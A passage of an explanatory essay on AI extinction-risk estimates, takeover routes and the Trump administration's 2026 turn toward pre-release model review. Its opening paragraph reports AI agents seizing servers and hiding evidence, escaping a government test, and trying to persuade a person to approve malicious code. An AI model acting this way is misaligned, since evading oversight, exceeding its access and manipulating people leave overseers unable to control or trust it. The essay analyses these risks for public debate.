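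AI systems have already taken some of the early steps. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents seized control of servers and tried to hide the evidence. *Inside the growing fear that AI could wipe out humanity* (Shulman, 2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that Anthropic's agents escaped from a British government test and tried to persuade a real person to approve malicious code. But hiding from an administrator takes far less capability than overpowering humanity, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems at the time couldn't cause a loss of control.

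The last step is the least developed. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argues that killing everyone would be harder than people assume. For example, a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 survivors. This is a fair objection to Hubinger's claim about AI killing all humans, but it is much less reassuring to a legislator, who would presumably want to prevent billions of deaths even if some people survived.

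People who fear superintelligence often argue that they don't need to know how it would defeat humanity, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without predicting its moves. But the beginner can be sure because such programs have won many games under fixed rules. No superintelligence has a record of conflict with humanity, and intelligence may matter less when winning also takes factories, electricity and time.

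The missing details do affect the probability. Suppose a route to extinction has four steps, each with a 50% chance if the earlier ones happen. The chance of completing it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A sceptic can lower this by adding steps. Someone more worried can raise it by adding routes. If there are three routes that share the first two steps and are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

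0.25 × (1 − 0.75³) = 14%.

Both calculations are legitimate, so a speaker who says 10% should be able to list the routes and steps behind it. Most leaders who give a figure have never done so in public. Marcus is right that they haven't demonstrated a complete route, but that alone doesn't show that the probability is close to zero.

### What changed the Trump administration's tone

On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked a Biden order requiring companies to share safety test results. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. By the spring of 2026 the administration was discussing a formal review of new models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported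 that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models.

Platformer attributed the change to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the government's actions support his explanation. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access from about 50 companies to 120, citing security, and the National Security Agency began using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. In June the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5. It later asked leading developers to voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Public anger about data centres may also have made it harder to defend leaving the industry unregulated.

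The stated probabilities seem to have had little direct effect. Amodei gave his 25% in Washington in September 2025, and Sacks accused his company of fear-mongering the following month. After Hubinger gave his figure a year later, Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. Earlier warnings may have helped indirectly, because the Commerce Department office that reviews the models began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, the year Hinton and others first raised the alarm. Trump's officials kept the office under a new name, so they could have it test Mythos before deciding whether Anthropic was exaggerating. Nobody can test Amodei's 25% in this way.
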